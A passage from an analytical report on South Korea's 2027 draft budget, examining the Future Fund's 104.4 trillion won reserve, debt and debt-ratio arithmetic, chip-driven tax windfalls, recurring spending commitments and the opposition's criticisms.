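| National debt (gross) | 1,412.8 | 1,519.8 | +107.0 |
| Future Fund reserve | 0 | 104.4 | +104.4 |
| Debt minus the reserve | 1,412.8 | 1,415.4 | +2.6 |

The remaining 2.6 trillion won is close to the managed deficit, as expected if other flows roughly cancel out. Net debt usually means debt minus all of a government's financial assets, but subtracting only the reserve is enough here because the dispute is about the reserve.

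The formula for the Fund's income makes the arrangement possible. *지출 93조·기금 104조 다 늘렸다…확장재정 이자만 35조 '눈덩이'* (이, 2026) quotes Park Jun-woo, an analyst at Hana Securities, who points out that the formula compares tax revenue with its trend and ignores spending. The Fund can therefore receive money even when the budget is in deficit, and a government could borrow to pay for a large increase in spending while still reporting large savings.

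Ryu Deok-hyeon, the president's fiscal secretary, defended the reserve on social media on 26 November. Ryu wrote that the 104 trillion won would not disappear because it was a financial asset of the state, and asked whether it was sound economics to count debts but not assets. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the 107 trillion won as money lost, but a weaker one to the PPP's chief spokesperson, Choi Bo-yun, who complained on the eve of Lee's speech that debt was growing in a year when the granary was overflowing. The debt does not fall even after subtracting the reserve, and a government with record revenue might reasonably aim to reduce it.

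The distinction may also explain Lee's remark to the Assembly about a net increase close to zero. The government planned to sell 222.8 trillion won of treasury bonds in 2027. About half of that, 110.7 trillion won, would repay maturing bonds, and the net increase would be 96.3 trillion. Lee's remark would be roughly right only if he meant debt minus the reserve.

### The debt ratio and the size of GDP

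김 reports that on the day of the speech, Jeong Jeom-sig, the PPP's floor leader, called the fall in the debt ratio a temporary illusion, because the chip boom had enlarged GDP while the debt itself kept growing.

Dividing the debt by the debt-to-GDP ratio gives the GDP used for each official figure. The table includes the government's previous plan for 2027, from 2025. That plan's debt figure comes from asiae.co.kr and its ratio from Particle.news.

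| Figure | Debt (trillion won) | Debt ratio | Implied GDP (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 1,304.5 | 49% | about 2,660 |
| 2026, original budget | 1,413.8 | 51.6% | 2,740 |
| 2026, after the supplementary budget | 1,412.8 | 50.6% | 2,792 |
| 2027, previous plan | 1,532.5 | 53.8% | 2,849 |
| 2027, draft | 1,519.8 | 48.3% | 3,147 |

If GDP had stayed at 2,740 trillion won, the debt planned for 2027 would be 55.5% of GDP, and the ratio would rise by 3.9 percentage points instead of falling by 3.3.

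That test is a little unfair to the government, since GDP grows in most years. The previous plan is a better comparison because it already allowed for ordinary growth. The debt ratio for 2027 is now 5.5 points lower than in that plan. The new debt figure would be 53.4% of the GDP assumed in that plan, compared with the 53.8% the government expected then, so lower debt accounts for only about 0.4 points of the drop. Jeong is right that a larger GDP explains nearly all of the improvement.

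The official comparison also relies on an outdated debt ratio for 2026. Kim, Lee and Kim, in a Reuters report, give the 2026 estimate as 51.6%, but this figure is based on the GDP forecast in the original budget. The government was already using 50.6% after the supplementary budget in April, and the economy grew faster than expected later in the year. If the growth from 2025 to 2027 were spread evenly over the two years, GDP in 2026 would be about 2,890 trillion won and the debt ratio about 48.8%. The ratio would then fall by only half a percentage point in 2027. This rough estimate suggests that much of the reported fall comes from comparing a new GDP forecast with an old one.

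The larger GDP is still real. A bigger economy can pay more tax and carry more debt, which is why economists measure debt as a share of GDP. Park Hong-keun, the planning minister, made this argument in September. According to 이데일리's *박홍근 "1300조 빚, 감당할 수 있느냐가 핵심* (2026), he said that the size of the debt and the speed of its growth mattered less than building an economy strong enough to bear it.

Park's argument depends on how much of the new GDP will last. The implied GDP rises by nearly 9% a year between 2025 and 2027. Forecasts of real growth, which leaves out price changes, are around 4% a year, so higher prices account for more than half of the increase. Chip prices presumably explain much of that. They can fall as quickly as they rose, but the debt would remain. If GDP in 2027 were 5% lower than the government expects, the debt-to-GDP ratio would be 50.8%. At 10% lower, it would be 53.7%,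 almost what the previous plan had forecast. Both figures leave out the extra borrowing that would follow a loss of tax revenue.

The government's plan assumes one or two more good years for chips, according to Financial News' *Fiscal spending to top 1,000 trillion won by 2030* (2026), so it does not require the boom to continue until 2030. The debt and debt-to-GDP ratio for 2030 imply a GDP of about 3,540 trillion won, or growth of 4% a year after 2027 before adjusting for inflation. That rate is not extravagant, but the plan does assume that the economy keeps all its gains from the boom.

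Lower debt also explains more of the improvement in the debt ratio in later years. Under the previous plan, national debt would have reached 1,788.9 trillion won in 2029, or 58% of GDP. The new plan projects 1,659.1 trillion, about 130 trillion less. Even on the old GDP forecast, that would be 53.8% of GDP, so lower debt accounts for more than four percentage points of the improvement by then. "Illusion" therefore describes the change in 2027 better than the change in 2029, though the lower debt also depends on taxes from the boom.

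The comparison also depends on which earlier plan is used. In mid-2025, shortly after Lee took office, the finance ministry projected debt of only 1,478.4 trillion won for 2027, according to asiae.co.kr. Debt in the draft is 41 trillion won higher than that despite the windfall, but 63 trillion won lower after subtracting the reserve.

In April 2026 the IMF projected that South Korea's debt ratio would rise faster than almost any other country's. Park replied that the projection might be overstated because the government had the debt under control, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's debt growth 'strictly managed'* (2026). The forecast was too gloomy, and the IMF lowered it in October. But the planned debt for 2027 has hardly changed since the previous plan, so the better ratio is mostly due to chip profits.

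### What the debt costs

Interest is a more direct measure of the burden than the debt ratio. Annual interest payments rise from 36.5 trillion won in 2026 to 53.3 trillion in 2030. Choi's figure of more than 110 billion won a day is correct for 2027. Interest rises more slowly as a share of GDP, from 1.3% to 1.5% over the same period, and the government has promised to keep it at about that level.

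South Korea would spend 1.5% of GDP on interest in 2027, below the average of 2.1% in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, according to 이 (2026), *'국민 세금으로 갚는' 적자성 채무, 2030년 1300조 원 넘는다*. Both figures cover interest payments by the whole of general government, a wider measure than national debt.

Interest of 42.8 trillion won is 7.3% of the national taxes forecast for 2027, down from about 8.5% in 2025. Without above-trend revenue, which the government can't count on, the share would be about 10%. A weaker chip industry could therefore make the debt harder to service even if interest rates did not rise.

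The government divides national debt into financial debt, which it can repay by collecting loans or selling assets, and deficit debt, which has no matching assets and which taxpayers must eventually repay. Deficit debt would rise from 1,025.2 trillion won in 2026 to 1,117.1 trillion in 2027 and 1,312.3 trillion in 2030, when it would make up 75.7% of national debt. Critics see this as a decline in the quality of the debt.

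The classification is somewhat misleading for 2027. Deficit debt grows by 91.9 trillion won that year, but the Fund acquires a reserve large enough to repay the whole increase. The bonds still count as deficit debt because the law does not tie the reserve to them. If a later government spends the reserve on projects, taxpayers will have to repay the bonds.

National debt also excludes some debts that the government might have to cover. The same report by 이 gives government guarantees of other borrowers' debts as 27.7 trillion won in 2026 and 157.3 trillion in 2030. The debts of 37 large public institutions rise from 778.3 trillion to 997.4 trillion won. Most of these borrowers will presumably repay their own loans, but a severe recession could force the government to rescue some of them while its tax revenue is falling.

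### The argument for repaying first

NABO, the PPP and the economists who criticised the Fund did not all want the same policy, but their case has a common core:

1. The government would borrow and save similar amounts in the same year.
2. The bonds would cost more than the savings earned.
3. If tax revenue fell later, the government could borrow at that point.
4. It should therefore sell fewer bonds in 2027 and keep a smaller reserve.

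Both sides accept that the plan involves borrowing about 100 trillion won and saving 104 trillion. Kim Woo-cheol, head of the Korean Association of Public Finance, compared it to drawing on an overdraft early and paying interest while waiting for a reason to spend the money.

The average interest rate on newly issued treasury bonds rose from 2.66% in 2025 to 3.76% in the first nine months of 2026, according to NABO. The rate passed 4% in June and reached 4.25% in September. The target return on the reserve, based on three-year bonds, was about 3.8%. On 100 trillion won, a gap of 0.45 percentage points would cost 450 billion won a year.

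The gap changes from month to month. Kim was among 52 members and current or former heads of economics associations who issued a statement against the plan on 26 November. 여 reports that they used October's average bond rate of 4.07% and an expected return of 3.85% to estimate a loss of more than 200 billion won a year. Both estimates are below 0.1% of total expenditure.

This comparison is not quite fair, because the government sells many bonds that last much longer than three years. Longer bonds usually carry higher rates, but they also protect the government against future rate increases. If market rates kept rising, the reserve would earn more as the government reinvested it, while the rate on the bonds already sold would stay the same. In a recession, the Bank of Korea would probably cut rates, so the reserve would earn less while the government paid the same interest on the bonds it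 sold in 2027.

Jeong also said common sense required the government to use the 104 trillion won to reduce the debt, and asked whether it was keeping the money to hand out before the 2028 general election. He offered no evidence of such a plan. Still, a government can spend savings more easily than it can borrow again after repaying debt, which matters more if one doubts that future governments will leave the reserve alone.

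### NABO's two ways to use the reserve

NABO wanted the planning and finance ministries to work out how much cash the government needed to stabilise public finances, and to use the rest of the reserve to reduce bond sales. It did not propose abolishing the reserve. In its example, selling 30 trillion won less in bonds would save about 1.23 trillion won a year in interest, at the 4.1% rate assumed in the budget.

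That figure leaves out what the 30 trillion won would have earned in the reserve, which is 1.14 trillion won a year at the target return of 3.8%. The government as a whole would be better off by only about 90 billion won a year. This benefit would be larger if the reserve earned less than its target, and it would disappear if the reserve earned 4.1% or more.

NABO described two ways to move the money. A transfer would give it permanently to the general account, which would then need to borrow less. A deposit would lend it to the Public Capital Management Fund, which could then sell fewer bonds to the market. The draft already included a deposit of 1 trillion won.

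| Use of 30 trillion won | National debt in 2027 (trillion won) | Future Fund reserve (trillion won) | If revenue later falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest it, as in the draft | 1,519.8 | 104.4 | The government sells investments |
| Transfer it to the general account | 1,489.8 | 74.4 | The government has less saved and may need to borrow |
| Deposit it with the Public Capital Management Fund | 1,489.8 | 104.4, of which 31 deposited | The Future Fund asks for its money back |

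A transfer is simple, but it leaves less money for the next shortfall. The 74.4 trillion won left in the reserve would still have covered the 2023 shortfall of 56.4 trillion won, the largest in recent years.

Money that the Future Fund deposits remains its asset, and it can ask for the money back. NABO warned that the government would have to set the deposits to mature when it expected to need the money, in case the Future Fund withdrew a large amount at once. The Public Capital Management Fund will have used the deposit to replace bonds, so it will probably have to sell new bonds to return the money, and the government would then be borrowing in a downturn after all. For the government as a whole, a deposit is therefore close to repaying debt now and borrowing later.

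The approach would still save the government interest if the downturn never comes or the Fund needs its money back only gradually. It would also keep a clear record of how much the general budget owes the Fund, which a transfer would not.

### The government's worry about the bond market

The draft used some of the windfall to limit borrowing. It reduced new bond sales by 12.5 trillion won from the earlier plan, almost exactly the change in the debt planned for 2027. It also finished repaying the public money spent on rescues after the financial crisis of the late 1990s, a goal the government had set in 2002. But only about 11% of the 116.9 trillion won that the Fund would not spend on projects went to reducing bond sales. The Assembly later cut bond sales by a further 5 trillion won.

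Park Chang-hwan, a senior budget official at the planning ministry, explained why the government had not gone further. According to 이's report on the bond plans, he said that moving the whole 104.4 trillion won into the general account would have raised spending growth above 27%. Using all of it to reduce debt would have cut total bond sales to somewhere above 100 trillion won, and Park said the bond market would then fail to form at all rather than become healthier.

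The arithmetic in the first half of this is correct, but it does not apply to what the PPP proposed. The party wanted to use the reserve to reduce debt, and repaying debt does not increase total spending.

The worry about the bond market has more merit. Pension funds and insurers buy government bonds regularly, and banks use the yields as a guide for pricing other loans. Total bond sales would fall from 222.8 trillion won to about 118 trillion, a sudden drop that could disrupt trading. The government might also find it harder to increase sales again a year or two later.

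Even so, Park seems to exaggerate. If the whole reserve went to reducing debt, national debt would still be about 1,415 trillion won at the end of 2027, almost the same as a year earlier. Investors would have fewer new bonds to buy, but the existing market would not shrink. In NABO's example, total bond sales would still be about 193 trillion won, which seems unlikely to stop a market from forming. Park's objection may be a reason to use the reserve gradually, but it does not explain why the government settled on 12.5 trillion won.

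### Borrowing in a downturn

The government's main reply, which Lee gave in his speech, was that a reserve would let it keep spending in a recession and still hold down new bond sales.

Suppose tax revenue falls 60 trillion won short in 2028 and the government does not cut spending. If it has kept the reserve, it can use it to cover the shortfall, leaving 44.4 trillion won in the reserve and national debt at 1,519.8 trillion. If it has used the reserve to reduce debt, it has to borrow the 60 trillion, which raises the debt from 1,415.4 trillion to 1,475.4 trillion. Debt minus the remaining reserve is 1,475.4 trillion won in both cases, so the government is equally well off apart from interest.

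So the reserve is worth its cost only if borrowing in the downturn would be expensive, slow or politically difficult. Borrowing often becomes cheaper in an ordinary recession, because the central bank lowers interest rates and investors look for safe assets. That favours repaying debt first. A reserve would be more valuable in a crisis where investors sold South Korean government bonds and yields jumped, though low debt would also help then by giving investors less reason to worry.

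A stronger justification for the reserve is political. A government that needs 60 trillion won of new bonds in a recession has to defend a sudden rise in debt, and it may cut useful spending to avoid the argument. With money already saved, it can act sooner. But the government would still have to decide whether to use the reserve for an ordinary shortfall of, say, 10 trillion won, and a reserve that is easy to use may be spent before a serious crisis.

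The IMF had welcomed the Fund as a buffer, but Kim Hak-soo of KDI said the government should explain why a separate fund would bring greater benefits than repaying debt or selling fewer bonds. The 52 economists asked for much the same explanation and invited the planning ministry and NABO to a public debate before the vote. Ryu replied the same day, saying it was responsible to both reduce bond sales and save something for future crises when revenue was plentiful. Ryu's answer supports doing some of each, but it does not explain why saving should receive more than eight times as much as reducing bond sales.

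### Saving out of a surplus

Kim Woo-cheol proposed a stricter rule, under which the government would restrain spending until it has a surplus, save no more than that surplus, and decide whether saving or repaying debt should come first. Under this rule, the draft would have had nothing to put into the reserve, because the managed balance was still slightly in deficit.

The rule would also prevent a government from presenting borrowed money as savings. Kim returned to this point the day after the budget passed. 박 reports that Kim thought it made sense to repay debt from a fund built from surpluses, but objected that using this Fund would mean repaying debt with borrowed money. That description is a little harsh, since the Fund's money comes from taxes, but the government can set those taxes aside only because it borrows to pay for other things.

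Hwang Sung-hyun, an economist at Incheon National University, put more weight on spending. Hwang argued that when tax revenue is abundant, the government can spend a little less and use the difference to repay debt or save for later. In Hwang's view, the Fund's basic fault was that the government added to its debt to build up a large reserve when revenue had risen so much. According to 라, Yang Jun-mo, an economist at Yonsei University, had similarly told the budget committee in October that the way to prepare for the future was to reduce debt and strengthen public finances.

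Hwang's suggestion would make a larger difference than moving money between the reserve and the debt. If total spending had grown by 8.1%, as in 2026, instead of 12.8%, the government would have spent about 34 trillion won less. Other things being equal, the managed balance would have been a surplus of around 31 trillion won, or 1% of GDP. The government could then have used that money to repay debt without reducing the planned reserve, or added it to the reserve without borrowing more.

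The opposition's demands were close to this. The PPP's proposed spending cut would have improved the government's net position by at least 30 trillion won. Its other demand, using the whole reserve to reduce debt, would have improved it by perhaps 200 to 450 billion won in the first year through lower net interest costs. Yet the larger number, 104.4 trillion won, attracted most of the attention.

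## Temporary revenue and lasting commitments

NABO expects the Future Fund's main source of money to run out after 2028. It also found a risk that nearly half of the Fund's project spending will recur every year. The government could therefore end up with lasting programmes and only temporary money to pay for them. How much this matters depends on whether tax revenue falls when the chip boom ends or stays near its new level.

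### How long the chip revenue could last

The government forecasts 584.4 trillion won in national taxes for 2027, 49.8% more than in the original 2026 budget, as 이 reports. The forecast is 40.7% above the supplementary budget but only 22% above the government's September estimate for 2026.

NABO forecasts 167.8 trillion won of above-trend revenue for 2027, slightly more than the government does. 임 reports that NABO expects some in 2028 too, but none in 2029 or 2030. NABO derived this partly from the government's own medium-term plan, so officials can't easily dismiss it as the view of a pessimistic outsider.

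Korea Pro's *South Korea’s 2027 budget aims to spread chip gains* (2026) warns that tax windfalls may disappear from 2029 onward. This could mean that tax revenue will slump, or that the ten-year trend will have caught up with revenue that stays high. The table below assumes that tax revenue stays at 584.4 trillion won from 2027. It also assumes that the ministry starts each trend from the latest complete year and keeps the growth rate implied by the 2027 draft, about 6.7% a year.

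| Budget year | Taxes in the latest complete year (trillion won) | Trend value (trillion won) | Above-trend revenue (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 373.9 (2025) | about 426 | about 158 |
| 2028 | 478.6 (2026) | about 545 | about 40 |
| 2029 | 584.4 (2027) | about 665 | none |

These figures are rough because they cover all national taxes and the boom would also raise the average growth rate. But they show that the Fund's income could fall to zero without the government losing any tax revenue. The same 584.4 trillion won would go to the ordinary budget, which could then pay for the Fund's projects.

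Even in that case, the government would have little margin because its planned deficit for 2030 is only just within its own limit. If tax revenue fell instead, the government would lose the Fund's income and a large part of its ordinary revenue at the same time.

The government is counting on one or two more good years for chips. *정부, 올해 63조 초과세수 전망…반도체 호황 영향* (최, 2026) reports that financial firms raised their forecast for the combined operating profits of Samsung and SK Hynix from 339 trillion won in February to 638 trillion in September. But memory chips have a long history of booms and slumps, partly because companies build factories when prices are high and then all start selling the extra chips at about the same time. A Seoul newspaper quoted by 이 considered the possibility of a full downturn within four or five years, and said the effect on public finances would depend on whether South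 Korea had another industry strong enough to absorb the shock.

A slump would take some time to reach the budget. Large companies pay part of their corporate tax in August and September, based on their profits in the first half of the year, and settle the rest the following spring. Corporate tax in 2027 will therefore come mostly from profits earned between mid-2026 and mid-2027. If chip prices fell in the second half of 2027, most of the fall in revenue would come in 2028.

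### How far the forecasts have missed

The government's tax forecasts have been poor for several years, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The amounts for 2023 to 2025 come from 임 (2026), *내년 세수 37%가 법인세…의존도 높아 세수 전망도 '출렁'*. The 2026 figure compares the September estimate with the original budget.

| Year | National taxes compared with the original budget (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | −56.4 |
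| 2024 | −30.8 |
| 2025 | −8.5 |
| 2026, estimate | +88.4 |

The official error for 2026 is smaller, at 63.2 trillion won or 15.2%, because the ministry measures it from the supplementary budget. The government had revised the budget only that spring. The error is still the fifth-largest on record, according to 최, and the largest since 2000.

Others also underestimated the surge. In June, 김 (2026) projected in *반도체·증시 호황에 초과 세수... 추경 전망보다 16조 더 걷힐듯* that tax revenue would exceed the supplementary budget's forecast by about 16 trillion won if it kept growing at the same rate. The chipmakers had not yet made their August and September tax payments.

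The forecast for 2027 tax revenue rose even more. On 24 August Park Hong-keun, the planning minister, in effect confirmed to the budget committee that revenue would exceed the government's earlier medium-term forecast by more than 100 trillion won, according to 이데일리's *박홍근 "내년 세수, 중장기 전기계획대비 100조 더 걷힌다* (2026). Eight days later, the draft budget put the difference at 172 trillion won.

The finance ministry uses an AI model to estimate companies' operating profits before they publish their accounts. Lee Hyoung-il, the finance minister, told the Assembly on 6 October that the model had not predicted the boom when the ministry used it in March. 임 notes that Lee gave no figures for the model's past errors, so lawmakers had little basis for judging whether it would be more accurate in 2027.

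The government forecast too much revenue when company profits were falling and too little when they soared. If that pattern continues, its forecast for the first year profits fall will be too high, and ministries will already be spending the money when the shortfall becomes clear. The Fund's rules add to the problem because the government sets the Fund's share from forecast rather than actual revenue, so if taxes fall short, it will have promised the Fund money it did not collect.

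Tax shortfalls could also be larger than before. Corporate tax, which changes more from year to year than most other taxes, made up 18.6% of national taxes in 2024 and would make up 37.1% in 2027. If the government overestimated 2027 taxes by the same percentage as it underestimated those of 2026, revenue would fall about 89 trillion won short of the forecast, slightly more than the shortfalls of 2023 and 2024 combined.

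Revenue can also be slow to recover. Taxes reached a record 395.9 trillion won in 2022, according to 이, and were still 22 trillion won lower in 2025.

### Spending that recurs every year

A recurring commitment is spending that continues every year unless the government stops it. A monthly allowance is the clearest example, because families come to rely on it and politicians rarely take it away. One-off spending, such as buying 10,000 GPUs, ends by itself, although someone must keep paying for the electricity to run them. A savings scheme is in between, because even if the state admits no new savers, it must keep contributing to existing accounts until they mature.

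NABO classified 21.2 trillion of the 45.4 trillion won for the Fund's projects (46.7%) as spending at risk of recurring. Its examples include the basic child allowance and the youth savings scheme, 여 reports. The IMF had similarly warned that using volatile revenue for permanent or fixed spending was risky, though it supported the Fund as a buffer, according to 여.

임 and 이 (2026), in *45조 미래대응기금, AI보다 현금지원에 1.6조 더 쏟았다*, identified seven programmes in the Fund that give people cash or similar direct support. Together they cost 7.04 trillion won. Four of them had a budget in 2026:

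| Programme | 2026 (trillion won) | 2027 draft (trillion won) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic child allowance | 2.48 | 2.93 | At least 200,000 won a month, with the age limit rising in steps to 12 |
| Youth savings scheme | 0.74 | 1.70 | No income test, larger state contributions |
| Rural basic income trial | 0.23 | 1.17 | 35 counties instead of 17, with the state paying 50% of the cost instead of 40% |
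| Rent support for young people | 0.13 | 0.23 | Larger budget |

The other three are grants for births and marriages and a savings fund for children, at a total of 1.01 trillion won.

The four programmes in the table cost 3.6 trillion won in 2026, so other parts of the budget were already paying for more than half of what the Fund would spend on them. The increase of 2.4 trillion won is small in a budget of 820.9 trillion, but much of it comes from changes that would be hard to undo. A government could probably delay raising the age limit for the child allowance, but stopping payments to families that already receive them would be much harder. Ending the rural trial would mean taking a basic income away from residents in 35 counties.

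Politicians talked mainly about cash payments, although these account for only part of the recurring spending. Even if NABO counted all seven programmes in full, 14.2 trillion won of the spending it identified must go to other things. Childcare workers' wages are one likely example, since they have to be paid every year, as family allowances do.

The planning ministry reportedly said that it could not yet reasonably predict the further costs of new and expanded programmes. This is understandable for a new research project, whose cost may depend on its results, but it is a poor excuse for the child allowance. The government knows how many children there are, how much it plans to pay for each and when it wants to raise the age limit. It could have published ten-year estimates with the bill, including one for a slump.

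### How long the reserve could pay for them

Suppose the Fund receives no new money after 2027 and the government ends all the Fund's projects except those that NABO thinks may recur. The remaining projects cost 21.2 trillion won a year, and the reserve of 104.4 trillion won pays for them from 2028. The table excludes investment returns and rising costs.

| What else the reserve must cover | Amount left for recurring programmes (trillion won) | Years of funding |
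|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 104.4 | 4.9 |
| A tax shortfall as large as in 2023 (56.4) | 48.0 | 2.3 |
| Shortfalls as large as in 2023 and 2024 (87.2) | 17.2 | 0.8 |
| A shortfall of 15.2% of the taxes forecast for 2027 (about 89) | about 15.6 | 0.7 |

Without a shortfall, the reserve lasts until late 2032. If it earned the target return of 3.8% a year, it would last about five and a half years, but costs growing at a similar rate would cancel out the gain. Another 40 trillion won of above-trend revenue in 2028, as in the earlier example, would add nearly two years. The recurring programmes are therefore in no immediate danger if tax revenue does not fall short.

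The result changes a great deal if the reserve also has to support the budget when tax revenue falls, as Lee described in his speech. One shortfall as large as that of 2023 would use more than half the reserve. Two bad years would leave less than a year's funding for the recurring programmes, and the government would have to find 21.2 trillion won a year elsewhere while the economy was still weak.

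A reserve of this size cannot pay for a permanent programme. The Fund would need about 558 trillion won, more than five times the planned reserve, to cover 21.2 trillion won a year indefinitely from returns of 3.8%.

The commitment is still manageable for a country as rich as South Korea. It equals about 5% of the taxes the government would expect in 2027 without the boom, so a future government could cover it with a moderate tax increase or cuts elsewhere. But both do more harm in a recession, when the government would be most likely to need them.

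### The PPP's charges

Jeong Jeom-sig, the PPP's floor leader, accused the government on 2 November of using a temporary rise in revenue to justify a lasting rise in spending. He cited NABO's report, which supports him on this point. 김 also reports three more specific charges, for which the evidence is mixed.

Jeong said that 61 of the Fund's projects, worth 18.3 trillion won, were old ones with new names. The finance committee's experts counted 53 such projects, worth 18.2 trillion won, so Jeong was essentially right.

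Moving old projects into the Fund freed money in the ordinary budget for other spending, and ministries will not easily give that money up. If the Fund runs out of money after the windfall ends, the ordinary budget will have to pay for both the old projects and whatever replaced them.

In his second charge, Jeong compared 17 trillion won of cash handouts with only 2 trillion for expanding chip production. The first figure is more than twice the 7.04 trillion that 임 and 이 found. Jeong may have included housing, scholarships or grants to businesses, but only a very broad definition of "cash" would reach 17 trillion, which is 37% of the Fund's project spending.

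The comparison with chips is also selective. The government also supports the industry from outside the Fund, mainly through the special account for semiconductors. The growth engines account, which pays for AI and advanced industry, spends 14.2 trillion won on projects, or 31% of the Fund's project spending. It is not obvious that chip production should get more, because the two big chipmakers are earning enormous profits and can pay for their own factories.

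A narrower version of the charge is correct. 임 and 이 counted 5.41 trillion won for four programmes to make South Korea more competitive in AI, 1.63 trillion less than for the seven cash programmes. Kim Jung-sik, an economist at Yonsei University, told them that cash support tends to reduce investment in new industries and technology, and that the government should plan now for a fall in revenue. Kim Woo-cheol of the University of Seoul called the rural basic income a typical income subsidy that had little to do with preparing for the future. He thought education and training for the AI age would suit the Fund better than contributions to young people's savings.

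Finally, Jeong charged that the government wanted the 104.4 trillion won reserve for handouts before the April 2028 general election. He called the Fund a "general election response fund", a play on its Korean name. The published plans do not show this. The government planned to invest the reserve in 2027, and Lee told the Assembly that he would use it when tax revenue fell short.

The same plans do not rule out using the Fund to win votes. The Assembly would normally vote on the Fund's 2028 spending in December 2027, about four months before the election, and the DP would probably have the votes to approve a large programme. The bill would also let the government use part of the reserve whenever policy required it. A law that allowed withdrawals only after a measured fall in tax revenue would have addressed Jeong's concern better than Lee's promise did. A government looking for votes might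 not need the reserve, since the new child and youth payments would start in 2027, before the election.

### The forum of 12 October

Jeong had also called the budget an example of "fiscal addiction". Yeom Myung-bae, an emeritus professor of economics at Chungnam National University, had used the phrase three weeks earlier at a forum on the budget organised by Park Soo-young, a PPP member of the finance committee. 뉴스토마토 reports that Yeom accused the government of believing public spending could solve everything, and said it was a great delusion to think handing out cash could achieve any goal.

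Yeom also rejected as entirely wrong what he called Lee's "seed theory", the idea that someone with no seed can borrow some, plant it and repay the loan from a larger harvest. His criticism goes too far, because governments and companies often borrow for investments that earn more than the interest. But the theory justifies only spending that produces a financial return. A better electricity supply for chip factories may eventually bring in more tax, while a rural basic income is unlikely to repay its cost, although it may be fair or help a village survive.

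The draft sets aside 104.4 trillion won and ends about 2,100 projects, so "addiction" is a poor description of it as a whole. The word fits the growth of recurring programmes somewhat better, since each new one makes it harder to spend less later. When academic critics used similar language in November, Ryu Deok-hyeon, the president's fiscal secretary, asked whether it was fair, according to 여. Ryu defended the reserve at length, though Yeom had not criticised it.

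Kim Woo-cheol, another speaker at the forum, said that if chip prices returned to normal after the boom, the debt ratio in 2030 could be about 12 percentage points higher than otherwise. He thought this would bring it very close to 90%, a limit he attributed to the IMF. The 12-point increase is plausible, but adding it to the ratio in the government's plan gives only about 61% of GDP. The total comes close to 90% only if it also includes the debts of large public institutions, which would be about 28% of GDP in 2030. Kim may have meant this broader measure, but it would not be comparable with the official debt ratio.

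Kim also said it was unacceptable to hold 104 trillion won without deciding what it was for. A reserve against unexpected shortfalls can't have a detailed spending plan, so this objection is stronger as a demand for rules on when the government may use the money.

Park Soo-young predicted that the Fund would have no money left when Lee's term ends in June 2030. If the Fund received nothing after 2027 and kept spending 45.4 trillion won a year, it would have 13.6 trillion won left at the start of 2030 and would run out that spring. Park's prediction is therefore possible, but it assumes no new money in 2028, when NABO expects some, and no cuts to projects.

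### The case for young people, families and the regions

The government rejects the division between investment and welfare that much of this criticism relies on. It regards support for education, young people and the regions as investment in the future, 여 reports. It also wants the chip boom to benefit more people, including those in rural counties that may not survive the loss of so many residents.

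Fairness is a reasonable basis for sharing a windfall, whether or not the payments make the economy grow, but only while the windfall lasts. If sharing it were the government's only aim, it could pay households a bonus that rose and fell with tax revenue. The draft budget instead raises the standard rate of the child allowance and opens the savings scheme to more people, and families will expect both to continue.

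The investment argument is stronger for some programmes than others. South Korea's working-age population is shrinking, so helping young couples have children could matter a great deal to the economy in twenty or thirty years. It is less clear that grants and allowances have this effect, because housing, working hours and the cost of education also influence whether couples have children. Helping young people save gives them some security, but it does not teach them a skill or create a job, which was Kim Woo-cheol's objection.

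At the budget committee's hearing on 30 October, DP lawmaker Jeong Tae-ho said that the previous government's emphasis on sound public finances had damaged the economy and left the country with more debt, according to 권. Opponents and some of the experts replied that increasing spending before reducing debt would pass the burden to future generations, and they wanted to abandon the Fund.

Jeong Tae-ho is right that cutting spending in a weak economy can reduce growth and tax revenue. But taxes also fell short in 2023 and 2024 because company profits collapsed, and corporate tax alone accounted for 39.8 trillion won of the 87.2 trillion won shortfall. Even if tight budgets made that slump worse, that is a stronger reason to protect spending in bad years, which requires saving in good ones, than to add permanent programmes during a boom.

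Park Hong-keun presented the Fund in August as a way to reduce the effects of volatile tax revenue, according to 김 and 송 (2026) in *박홍근 "100조 이상 미래대응기금, 세수 변동성 완화장치로"*. At the Assembly's audit on 8 October, 이 reports, Park told a PPP lawmaker who wanted to withdraw it that it was "a fund that saves the future". The child allowance shows why it is hard for one fund both to absorb swings in revenue and to invest in the future. Couples deciding whether to have a child need to believe that the allowance will still be there in ten years, which is an argument against paying for it from a fund that depends on chip prices. The Assembly later moved the allowance and ten other programmes to other parts of the budget, which will have to keep paying for them after the boom.

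## Who controls the money and who shares in it

Under the draft, the government could have raised the Future Fund's project spending by up to 13.6 trillion won in 2027 without asking the Assembly. The PPP objected that this would weaken the Assembly's power over the budget. Existing law entitles local governments and schools to about 40% of domestic taxes, which would have given them more than 60 trillion won of the above-trend revenue. The government proposed to change both entitlements so that most of this money went into the Fund.

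### The discretion limit

When the Assembly approves a public fund's plan, it votes on an amount for each main item, which is roughly a programme and often contains several projects. Article 70 of the National Finance Act lets the government move money between projects within an item, but the government must normally send the Assembly a revised plan to change the item's total. It may skip this step if the change is within the discretion limit of 30% for financial funds and 20% for all others.

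Financial News' *162 Trillion-Won Future Response Fund May Escape Parliamentary Control* (2026) reports that the government appears to have treated the Future Fund as a financial fund. Ministries have less freedom with the budget accounts, where they cannot move money between programmes without the Assembly's prior approval. They usually need a supplementary budget to spend more in total.

The limit on how much the government can add without a vote applies to a whole main item, so the budget for one project within it can change by a larger percentage. Suppose a main item holds 6 trillion won, with 4.7 trillion for the Korean frontier AI model and 1.3 trillion for smaller projects. (The 4.7 trillion is real, and the other two amounts are invented.) With a 30% limit, the government could add 1.8 trillion won without a vote and give all of it to the model, raising its budget by 38%. With a 20%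 limit, it could add 1.2 trillion.

The government could pay for the increase from the Future Fund's starting reserve of 104.4 trillion won, without cutting other items. If it raised every project item by the full 30%, it could spend 13.6 trillion won on top of the 45.4 trillion the Assembly had approved. At 20%, the maximum increase would be 9.1 trillion. It could not start a new main item this way, because each increase is a percentage of the amount already approved for that item.

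이 warns that the amount under the government's control could grow as more excess revenue enters the Fund. This would happen if the new money goes to projects. Money that stays in the reserve does not raise the limit on any project, although it makes the limit easier to use.

The longer deadline for regional subsidies would add to this discretion. Ministries could carry money over without a new vote, but they would have to report the amounts to the finance and planning ministers, the state auditors and others.

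### Flexibility against parliamentary control

A DP official told Financial News that the 30% limit was for consistency with financial funds, which already had it, and did not need much thought. Another expected the Assembly to adjust the clause but said every fund had some discretion of this kind.

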